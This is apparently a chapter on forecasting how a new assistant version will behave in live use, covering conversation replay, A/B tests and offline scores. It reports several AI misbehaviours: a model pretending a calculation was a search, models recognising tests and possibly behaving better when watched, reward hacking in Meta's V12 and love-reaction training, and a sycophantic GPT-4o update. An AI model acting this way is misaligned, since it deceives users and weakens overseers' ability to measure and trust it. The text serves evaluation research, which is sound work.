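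Calculator hacking is when the model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Its true rate was 21 times the rate forecast from replay. If Heron gave 20 million answers a week, an error this large would mean the team expected 340 cases and got about 7,000. For the faults in the last three rows, the forecasts predicted a fall from the old rate, but the true rate rose.

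Replay had the smaller error for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. This is useful because large changes matter most to a release decision, but a team doesn't know in advance which faults will change. Heron's team could investigate when a replay forecast is far from Heron 6's live rate, and otherwise keep that rate as its best guess.

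The evidence that replay forecasts better than the hard-prompt tests is also weaker than it first appears. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these did not beat the hard-prompt tests by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The researchers then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The new forecasts did beat the hard-prompt tests by a significant margin (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers corrected a mistake that had weakened the hard-prompt forecasts, and p rose to 0.047. They say this last result should not count as confirmation.

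### Two sources of error

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live product, or because users bring different conversations to the new version. Suppose Heron 7 invents sources at these rates per 100,000 answers:

- 20 when it replays Heron 6's conversations before release
- 25 when it replays Heron 7's own conversations after release
- 50 in the live product

The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.25 and the unfaithful replay for a factor of 2, so the forecast is 2.5 times too low. The two errors can also cancel. If the rates were 20, 10 and 20, the forecast would look perfect despite both errors.

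At OpenAI, the largest errors came mainly from the replay itself. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. They will need a later release to test whether the fix works.

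Heron's team can check for this problem before release by having Heron 6 replay its own conversations. If Heron 6 shows a fault at 30 per 100,000 in replay and 60 in live use, replay misses half the cases. The team could then double its forecast for Heron 7, provided the distortion affects both versions equally. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a similar check on GPT-5.4, which revealed "sometimes significant biases" in the estimates. It is safer to compare the candidate's replay rate with the live version's replay rate than with a live rate, because shared distortions largely cancel. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change in this way.

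Tools make a faithful replay much harder. A web search may return different results a month later, and an unreleased model with access to a real mailbox could do the very damage that the team is trying to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model invent the tools' responses when it replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost a coin toss, when the simulator could use:

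- the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool responses
- read-only access to network services

Changes in what users ask caused smaller errors, and newer conversations might reduce them further. OpenAI drew its samples from long periods, such as seven weeks for GPT-5.2. The rate of the median fault varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes came between releases. Last week's conversations may therefore resemble next week's more closely than conversations drawn from two months would. However, system prompt updates during a release could explain some of the weekly variation. A short period also contains fewer conversations and may miss seasonal uses such as exam revision.

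### How models recognise a test

Replay has another advantage over tests that people write, because a model is less likely to recognise it as a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

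To measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written before answering for signs that it was thinking about a test.

| Measure | Live conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
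| The model reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Ordinary tests are easy to spot because of their form. The copy's reasoning mentioned exam-style questions and instructions to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Most of the live conversations that it mistook for tests came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The first row shows what the model can recognise when asked, which is much more than it mentions unprompted. A model can suspect a test without writing this down, so its true awareness during a test probably lies between the first row and the other two.

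Replay removes most of these clues because the conversation is real up to the last message. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for live ones, and the replay rates for the other two measures were within 2.6 times the live rates. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in this experiment, whereas Heron 7 would be reading long answers that Heron 6 wrote, and the difference in style might be a clue.

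Later evidence on coding is less reassuring. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Monitors flagged 34 serious faults by Astra in the replays and 73 by Sol. Astra may behave better, but the difference could also arise because it suspected a test more often. When OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious faults. That makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but it can't exclude suspicions that Astra left out of its reasoning, and the same document reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did.

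OpenAI puts more weight on its test of realism because the original sessions came from several models. In that test, a judge mistook Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time. The test measures whether another model can spot the simulation, which is not quite the same as whether Astra suspects one.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment from awareness that comes from the task. Even in a perfect replica of the product, a model may reasonably suspect a test if it is given a high-stakes task that is rare in ordinary use. Replay avoids this by using ordinary tasks, but therefore tests few dangerous situations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a compromise called LURE,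 which adds a test request to the end of a real session. The context is then realistic, but the share of bad answers no longer estimates how often they will occur in live use.

A team can also use live conversations to check its existing tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentioned being in a test during safety evaluations with how often it did so on live prompts. The rates were similar except for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In those cases, Beam sometimes pointed out the attempt, which the developers think may be beneficial.

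### Public conversations for outside auditors

Researchers outside a company can't normally replay its private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to have their conversations published. The team picked 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last answer in each.

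The average forecast from WildChat was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. An auditor could use them to tell a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but they are much too imprecise to show whether a new release has made a fault 50% more common.

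The average also hides large differences between faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the experiment to five OpenAI models, and 95% of their forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. The errors were about 37 times larger for six faults closely connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

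Auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, which makes some kinds of dishonesty hard to detect. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for these faults rose only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for answers that conceal uncertainty.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained any misbehaviour. For 11 of these models, they compared the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, and found a rank correlation of 0.97. They suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, so the agreement is weak evidence that testing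 with WildChat prompts can detect dangerous behaviour. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

Auditors' main difficulty is that they can't check their own forecasts. OpenAI could calculate the errors only because it knew the live rates. WildChat might also be less useful for forecasting the behaviour of another company's assistant, since its users were talking to OpenAI's models. If companies published live rates for a few common faults, auditors could at least correct for consistent errors.

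### Faults too rare to appear

Suppose Heron 7 writes 100,000 replayed answers and the graders find no case of a certain fault. The fault may still exist. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

For 100,000 answers, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad answers is about 3 in 100,000. If Heron gives 20 million answers a week, that allows up to 600 bad ones a week. This bound holds only if the graders catch every bad answer. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

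If a fault occurs once in ten million answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million replayed answers is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 10%. The team would need to replay about 30 million answers for a 95% chance. Heron's users would meet such a fault about twice a week. That rate may be tolerable for a rude remark, but not for instructions that could kill someone.

An audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour often needs more than one case to detect a fault. When OpenAI searched about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, it assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. A fault with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would appear 20 times on average and fewer than ten times only 0.5% of the time. The audit found nothing new, which is reassuring only as far as the assumption holds. The only evidence for the assumption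 is that an audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That fault was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

A team can find more rare faults with the same number of answers by sampling risky topics more heavily. Suppose 2% of Heron's answers concern medicines, and one in 5,000 of these gives a dangerous dose. A random sample of 100,000 answers would contain about 2,000 on medicines and probably no dangerous dose. If the team instead replays 50,000 answers on medicines, it can expect ten cases. It then multiplies the rate among these answers by the topic's true share, 2%, to get an overall rate of 0.4 in 100,000. This works only for risks the team has thought of.

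Extrapolation is another option. Even a question that gets a harmless answer has some small probability of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to measure these probabilities for a small set of questions, find how the highest ones grow as the set gets larger, and extend that trend to much larger sets. In tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 questions from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is accurate enough for an early warning, but the forecasts can depend heavily on which questions are sampled.

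Generating more answers can't fix every gap in replay. Replay normally produces one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to Heron 7's shorter reply. Simulated users can approximate that reaction. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but they were counting faults in single answers. Old conversations also contain few requests for abilities that only the new version has.

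### Privacy and consent

Replay reuses messages that people wrote for other purposes, some of which discuss their health, work or family. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only overall rates.

These precautions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A detailed story about a dispute with a landlord may identify the tenant even without a name, and the landlord never agreed to this use of the conversation. General permission to improve models is also less specific than the consent that WildChat's users gave. But WildChat's conversations are public, so anyone can search them for personal details, while a company can restrict access to its own. Heron's makers could reasonably ask for separate permission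 for replay, limit who may read the results, and delete the copies when a user deletes the original.

Privacy rules can also make forecasts less accurate. If 30% of Heron's users refuse permission, and a fault is twice as common in their conversations, the true rate will be 1.3 times the forecast. Removing personal details also changes the text the candidate reads. OpenAI found more fabricated facts in its replays with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, and suspected that its removal of identifying details had caused some false alarms. Heron's team could measure this effect by replaying volunteers' conversations both with and without the personal details.

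## Live A/B tests and whether earlier scores predict them

Replayed conversations show what Heron 7 would write, but not whether people would find it useful or come back the next day. An A/B test can show what people do with each version. It randomly splits users into two groups, gives each group one version, and compares the groups over the same days. Outside events, such as a school holiday, affect both groups alike, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version.

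### Assigning users and fixing the readout

The program assigns versions by user, so each person sees the same one throughout the test. It typically combines the account number with the experiment's name and scrambles the result into a number from 0 to 99. Accounts whose scrambled number is below 10 get Heron 7, and those from 10 to 19 form the comparison group on Heron 6.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), a study of software agents, assigned each conversation to a variant instead, so one person could use several variants. This can work when the outcome is a rating of a single conversation, but it doesn't work for return visits, because if someone uses both versions and later comes back, nobody can tell which version brought them back.

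Many assigned users never open Heron during the test, so the version can't affect them. If only 40% of users open it, an effect of one percentage point among those users shrinks to 0.4 points among everyone assigned. Exposure logging avoids this by recording when each user first reaches the point where the versions could differ, so that the analysis can include only those users. The rule has to work the same way in both groups. If the program logs users only after the first answer loads, and Heron 7 is slower, impatient users will leave before being logged in the Heron 7 group alone.

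Counting the users in each group can reveal this fault. Suppose the log contains 99,000 users of Heron 7 and 101,000 of Heron 6. If each user were equally likely to get either version, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tests, so the team should look for a bug before reading any other result. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report on a tool that suggests code as programmers type, describes the same check, which none of its experiments failed.

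Before the test starts, the team also sets the main measure, the length of the test, and the guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. Seven days is a common length because it includes every day of the week once. Microsoft ran most of its tests for at least that long.

A release can harm a guardrail measure even when the test shows no significant change in it. In one Copilot test, the amount of accepted code that programmers kept after five minutes fell by 2.4%, with a margin of 6 points either way, so the true loss could have been about 8%. Microsoft therefore delays a release when the margin is too wide to rule out a serious loss. False alarms become more common as the number of measures grows, as with nightly benchmarks. A test can also miss a fault that none of its measures captures, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

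### Peeking and novelty

As in a preference study, checking the results of a seven-day test every morning and stopping once they are significant produces more false positives, here about 17% instead of 5%. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the error rate approaches 100% if the monitoring never ends. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation with no true effect and a check after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while tests designed for repeated checks kept the rate below 5%.

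*Always Valid Inference* (2015) defines p-values that remain correct whenever the team decides to stop the test. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes confidence intervals with the same property, which Adobe offers to its customers. With 95% probability, such an interval contains the true effect every time the team checks the results, whereas an ordinary interval gives this guarantee for only one check. However, a common version is at best about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many users to reach the same width.

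Heron's team could use both kinds of interval. It needs to be able to stop the test on the second day if Heron 7 gives dangerous advice, so the wider intervals suit measures of harm. It can check engagement once, on day seven, with an ordinary interval.

Novelty effects are harder to correct for. People may use a new version more because they are curious about it, or less because it disrupts their habits. Suppose Heron 7 raises use by 4% on the first day and the effect halves every two days. The average gain over the first seven days will be 1.8%, but by day 14 the gain will be below 0.05%.

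Li and colleagues compared three-day and seven-day readouts for 286 comparisons at Meta. No effect that was significant at both points changed sign, and the result (up, down or unclear) was the same at both points 87.8% of the time. Novelty therefore seems unlikely to reverse an effect during the first week, but these data can't show what happens in the second week. Heron's team could plot the effect by days since first exposure, look separately at new users, who have no habits to disrupt, and keep a small group on Heron 6 for another month.

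### Engagement breadth and depth

Engagement can rise because more people use an assistant or because the same people use it more. Nie and colleagues define a measure for each. For breadth, let Y be 1 if user i was active on day d and 0 otherwise. For a test with D days and n users in a group:

breadth = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Yᵢ₁ + Yᵢ₂ + … + Yᵢ_D)/D

This is the average share of days on which a user was active. Someone who uses Heron on three days out of seven contributes 3/7. For depth, let Sᵢ be the user's total activity during the test, such as messages sent:

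depth = Σᵢ Sᵢ / (number of users with Sᵢ > 0)

For both measures, the lift is 100 × (new version/old version − 1).

Breadth includes every user in the analysis, so random assignment keeps the two groups comparable. Depth excludes users who did nothing, and the new version can change which users are left out. In the table below, 1,000 people in each group open Heron. With Heron 6, 300 of them send 25 messages each, 100 send five each, and the rest send none.

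| Version | Active users | Messages | Depth | Messages per exposed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 6 | 400 | 8,000 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Heron 7, if it drives away the 100 light users | 300 | 7,500 | 25 | 7.5 |
| Heron 7, if it attracts 100 more light users | 500 | 8,500 | 17 | 8.5 |

Driving people away raises depth by 25%, and attracting them lowers it by 15%, even though no remaining user changed their behaviour. The last column avoids this problem because its denominator includes everybody. A team that reports depth should also report this figure.

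Both lifts are ratios, so the uncertainty of both groups affects them. Nie and colleagues use Fieller's method. If T and C are the two groups' averages and s_T and s_C their standard errors, the 95% interval contains every ratio r for which

|T − rC| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_T² + r²s_C²)

They calculate the standard errors from one total or average per user. This matters because a person's seven days are not seven independent observations.

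### How many users a test needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level is about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/(p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose 40% of Heron's users return on a given day. To detect a rise to 40.5%, the team needs about 150,000 users in each group. If it puts 10% of its million weekly users in each group, it can reliably detect only changes of about 0.6 percentage points or more.

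Using all seven days reduces the number of users the test needs, but by less than a factor of seven, because a user's days are correlated. If the correlation between any two days is 0.5, averaging over the week reduces the variance to 4/7 of its value for a single day. The test then needs about 86,000 users per group, which Heron has.

Rare harms also need large samples because even a large group produces few cases. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations, the team needs about 235,000 conversations in each group, which would produce about 24 cases with Heron 6 and 47 with Heron 7. At four conversations per user, 59,000 users in each group could supply them in a week if conversations by the same person were independent. The team also needs graders that can find the cases, since few users will report them.

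Detecting a rise in harmful conversations from one to two in a million would take 23.5 million conversations per group. Two groups of that size would take up all of Heron's traffic for almost 12 weeks, and Heron 7 would produce about 47 harmful conversations before the team had its answer. A live test therefore can't replace sampling risky topics before release.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

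Nie and colleagues report the longest published series of live tests on a conversational model. The model plays characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mostly for entertainment and companionship. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by spring 2025. Meta tested each later version against the one then in use in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

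Before each test, reward models compared answers from the new version with those from its predecessor. A reward model is trained on human choices to score answers, and the assistant is then trained to raise that score. The table gives one reward model's win rates for the new version on prompts from real users and from internal testing. The margins are approximate 95% intervals.

| Version | Breadth lift | Depth lift | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
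|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

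Six of the eight versions Meta deployed increased both breadth and depth, while V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Meta reports that seven versions rose on both, but that count is correct only for each measure separately. On each measure, five of the eight versions had gains clearly above zero.

Some of the gains came from new functions. V9 could draw a picture on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version, and V10 began to offer pictures unprompted. Engagement rose with each new version, but the tests don't show how much the conversation itself improved.

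The series also gives a little evidence on whether human preference studies predict live results. Before launch, people preferred V2, V3 and V4 to their predecessors in 51.3%, 50.4% and 50.2% of comparisons. In small live tests, depth rose by 3.2%, 2.6% and 2.1%, respectively. Both measures rank the three versions in the same order, but the last gain could easily be due to chance, and the rankings would match by luck one time in six.

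### What went wrong with V12

V12 scored higher on user prompts than any other version. The reward model rated its answer above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, and a second reward model, which compared the two answers directly, did so in 66.8%. But in the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

V12's win rate of only 43.7% on the internal prompts was a warning. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards kinds of answers for which the reward model had little data and gave unreliable scores. V12 had learned to score well on prompts like those used to train it, but the improvement did not carry over to other conversations.

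Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. The evidence for this limit is weak, because V11 and V14 also exceeded it on user prompts, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth of all eight versions. A large gap in win rate between the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign, since the gap was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for the others. However, a rule based on one failure could easily be wrong.

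In the published figures, the win rate on user prompts and the lift in breadth have a correlation of about 0.85 across the seven versions other than V12. Adding V12, a single heavily optimised version, lowers the correlation to 0.50.

### Meta's audit of an offline score

Li and colleagues audited the offline score that Meta uses to choose candidates for its scarce live tests. Given a conversation and an answer, a classifier estimates the chance that the user will start a new session within six hours. Each candidate answers a fixed set of 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and the raw score is the difference between the average estimate for its answers and the average for the current version's.

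A forecast of this kind depends on three links:

- **From label to outcome.** Returning within six hours has to reflect the engagement that the live test measures over seven days.
- **From classifier to behaviour.** The classifier has to respond to meaningful differences between candidates, including behaviour that was absent from its training data.
- **From test set to experiment.** The chosen prompts, the averaging and the final conversion have to preserve the differences that appear among real users.

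Improving a later step can't correct a fault in an earlier one. If people return within six hours because the first answer was useless, a classifier that predicts returns more accurately still won't identify useful answers.

To convert the raw score into a forecast, the researchers combined it with other facts known before the test. The most important was whether the candidate belonged to a higher, lower or equal capability tier, a rough class of model strength. They then froze this composite score and applied it to later experiments. A call counts as correct if the forecast and the live result are both clearly above zero or both clearly below it. The summary measure is

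F1 = 2 × correct calls/(all calls + significant live effects)

The main test had 113 comparisons from eight experiments, and 68 of the live effects were significant.

| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw | 72 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Composite | 75 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw | 40 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Composite | 42 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
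| 35 between tiers | Raw | 32 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Composite | 33 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |

The overall improvement comes almost entirely from comparisons between tiers, where the raw score nearly always predicted the wrong direction. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, all 22 of the raw score's predictions between tiers were also wrong, and a rule that used only the difference in tier got the direction right every time. Much of the composite's success therefore comes from identifying the stronger model, which the team can do without any test.

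Heron 6 and Heron 7 share a tier, so the middle rows of the table matter most to Heron's team. In those rows, the composite's 3.7-point advantage could be due to chance. Across both batches, the composite made 54 calls within tiers, of which the live test confirmed 25 (46%) and contradicted none. The composite can therefore help the team choose which candidates to test live, but it is much too weak to replace a live test.

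The calibrated score still did better than the alternatives. On a different set of 157 comparisons, one version of it reached an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline methods at Meta, a mixture of model judges and rule-based checks, reached 46.7%. The figures for two of the five are approximate.

Simulated users also seemed to help. On 1,000 selected conversations, F1 rose from 68.2% with a single answer to 81.9% after three further simulated turns, then fell to 76.2% after eight. But in a broader set of 218 comparisons, the gain from three turns was only 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7.

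Li and colleagues computed every forecast in their audit before its experiment began, but chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. Comparisons within one experiment can share a control group, so the 113 comparisons contain less information than 113 independent ones would. When each experiment counts equally, the composite's F1 is 63.0%, compared with 16.0% for the raw score. The audit covers only candidates that received a live test, so nobody knows how many good ones the score would have discarded. The researchers recommend the score for setting priorities and leave release decisions to experiments and human review, partly because engagement does not measure whether users benefit.

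### Copilot's links between offline and online scores

Evidence from GitHub Copilot is less encouraging. Microsoft compared offline scores with live results for 20 candidates in two phases of development. In the first phase, a single model replaced the separate models for two kinds of code edit. In the second, it also took over code completion at the cursor.

Two correlations changed sign between the phases. Candidates that more often made no suggestion tended to leave programmers with more accepted code in the first phase (a rank correlation of 0.28 after five minutes) and less in the second (−0.19). How often a candidate withheld a suggestion that programmers had previously accepted also correlated positively with accepted code in the first phase (0.41) and negatively in the second (−0.10). A plausible reason is that a separate model could still complete the code in the first phase when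 the candidate suggested nothing, whereas in the second phase the candidate had to complete code as well.

One relationship kept the same direction in both phases. A model judge estimated how often programmers would accept or reject each candidate's suggestions, and candidates with a better ratio of estimated acceptances to rejections had fewer dismissals in live use. The correlation was −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second.

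Another offline test was based on recorded editing sessions. In the first phase, its total score had a correlation of 0.25 with accepted suggestions but 0.84 with dismissed ones. It may have given higher scores to candidates that made more suggestions, whether or not users wanted them. A test for Heron that gives points for every useful fact could also favour long answers.

None of these correlations remained significant after Microsoft corrected for the number of relationships tested. Each phase had at most ten candidates, so the changes of sign may be due to chance. Copilot's users also edit code instead of holding conversations. A correlation from last year's candidates may not hold after a change in what the assistant does, so Heron's team should check it again after each major change.

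Microsoft tested 24 Copilot candidates. For the two it released, it reported effects measured in the same experiments it had used to choose them. Picking the best results from many candidates favors lucky ones, so those figures are probably inflated, as with the best of twenty checkpoints. Heron's team could repeat the winning test with new users before announcing a figure.

### Love reactions as a forecast and as a reward

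The strongest correlation comes from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, where users can mark an answer with a heart. About one answer in a thousand receives this "love reaction". In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a million examples to predict it. They averaged the classifier's scores over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten models. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests.

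With ten models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so it is clearly strong. But the classifier was predicting the same kind of reaction it had learned from, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict. Also, none of the ten models had been trained directly on love reactions.

The researchers then used the classifier as a reward. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to predicted love reactions, and compared them in a live test.

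| Measure | No weight | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions, because they had learned from the training data to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the worst cases, the version with the highest weight said goodbye at every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish.

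The table shows that the model lost helpfulness and safety as it gained love reactions, although Han and colleagues write that it maintained both. They consider the version with the lower weight a reasonable compromise. Its gain of 9.7% is less certain than it looks, because the researchers assigned users at random but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. If correlation between the same user's reactions raises the variance by more than about 17%, the gain is no longer significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.02 with ten prompts per user would be enough. The gain of 28% would remain significant after a much larger correction.

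The extra hearts also probably didn't make many people stay. In Meta's data, users who gave hearts to a share of answers ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The 28% gain raised the share of answers with hearts from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held for such small changes, the odds would rise by only about 0.02%.

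### Why training on a score can spoil its forecasts

Suppose Heron's team scores each candidate by adding the share of its answers that solve the user's problem to half the share that end with a warm farewell. Among ten past candidates, the share of answers that solved the problem ranged from 50% to 80%, while the share with a warm farewell ranged only from 10% to 14%. Differences in problem-solving could change the score by up to 0.30, and differences in farewells by at most 0.02. The score would therefore have ranked the candidates almost perfectly by how many problems they solved.

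The team now trains Heron 7 to raise this score. Adding farewells is easier than solving more problems, and raising the farewell rate from 10% to 90% adds 0.40 to the score. Even if the share of solved problems falls from 80% to 70%, the score rises by 0.30 overall. The old correlation was real, but it came from candidates whose training gave them no reason to add farewells.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) gives formal conditions under which a language model's output can stand in for a human outcome. One condition, surrogacy, is that the change being tested affects the human outcome only through what the score captures. Another, comparability, is roughly that the score and the outcome are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the calibration data. Training on the score can violate both. For example, a candidate assistant might learn to add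 farewells, which raise the score without solving the user's problem and make the candidate unlike those in the calibration data.

A score needs calibration even when nobody has trained on it. In Persson's test on data from Upworthy, a website that ran many experiments on its headlines, a model's raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Adjusting the outputs to human data recovered the rest.

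Meta's two cases failed for different reasons. With love reactions, the classifier still predicted the direction of change. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, but hearts became a weaker sign of a good answer. With V12, the reward model no longer predicted what users would respond to. A team that checks only whether its score still predicts its own label would notice the V12 failure but miss the one with love reactions.

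Choosing between finished candidates by their scores creates a milder version of the same problem. If the team picks the highest-scoring of twenty checkpoints, it may favour one with slightly more farewells, but it can only choose from those twenty. Training can produce far more extreme behaviour, because every step moves the model towards whatever raises the score. The audit by Li and colleagues concerns choosing between candidates, so if Meta began to train on its composite score, the 81.1% result would be weak evidence about the new models.

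Heron's team should therefore keep at least one measure that it never uses for training, and build it from different prompts and labels. A second scorer based on the same data may share the first one's mistakes, as Meta's two reward models did with V12. After training on a score, the team also needs new live tests to check whether the score still predicts anything useful.

Scores can lose accuracy even without such pressure. Nie and colleagues measured how often successive reward models agreed with human annotators, where guessing would give 50% agreement. The model from September 2024 agreed 72.5% of the time on the latest batch of choices it had learned from, but only 55.8% on a batch from November. Retraining with the newer choices raised agreement on the November batch to 72.5%.

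## Deciding on release when the evidence conflicts

Suppose that in the live test, people rate Heron 7's answers higher than Heron 6's and come back more often. But two staff members who have spent a week talking to Heron 7 report that it praises every idea they show it, and no test in the suite measures praise. OpenAI faced much the same choice in April 2025 with a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company released the update and began to withdraw it four days later.

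### Release gates and the non-inferiority rule

A release gate combines a measure, a limit and a consequence. If a candidate misses the limit on a blocking measure, the release stops until the team fixes the fault. If it misses the limit on a tracked measure, decision-makers see the result but may release anyway. A team can't make every measure blocking, because more gates produce more false alarms, as more nightly benchmarks do.

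In spring 2025, the tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress.

The obvious limit, "no statistically significant loss", favours careless testing, because a small test rarely finds anything significant. A non-inferiority rule puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The team agrees on the largest loss it would accept, Δ, and releases only if

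d − 1.96 × SE > −Δ

Here d is the candidate's score minus the live version's, and SE is the standard error of d. The left side is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for d.

Suppose graders mark whether each conversation solved the user's problem. Heron 6 succeeds in 80% of conversations, and the team will accept a drop of at most one percentage point in that rate. The table treats conversations as independent.

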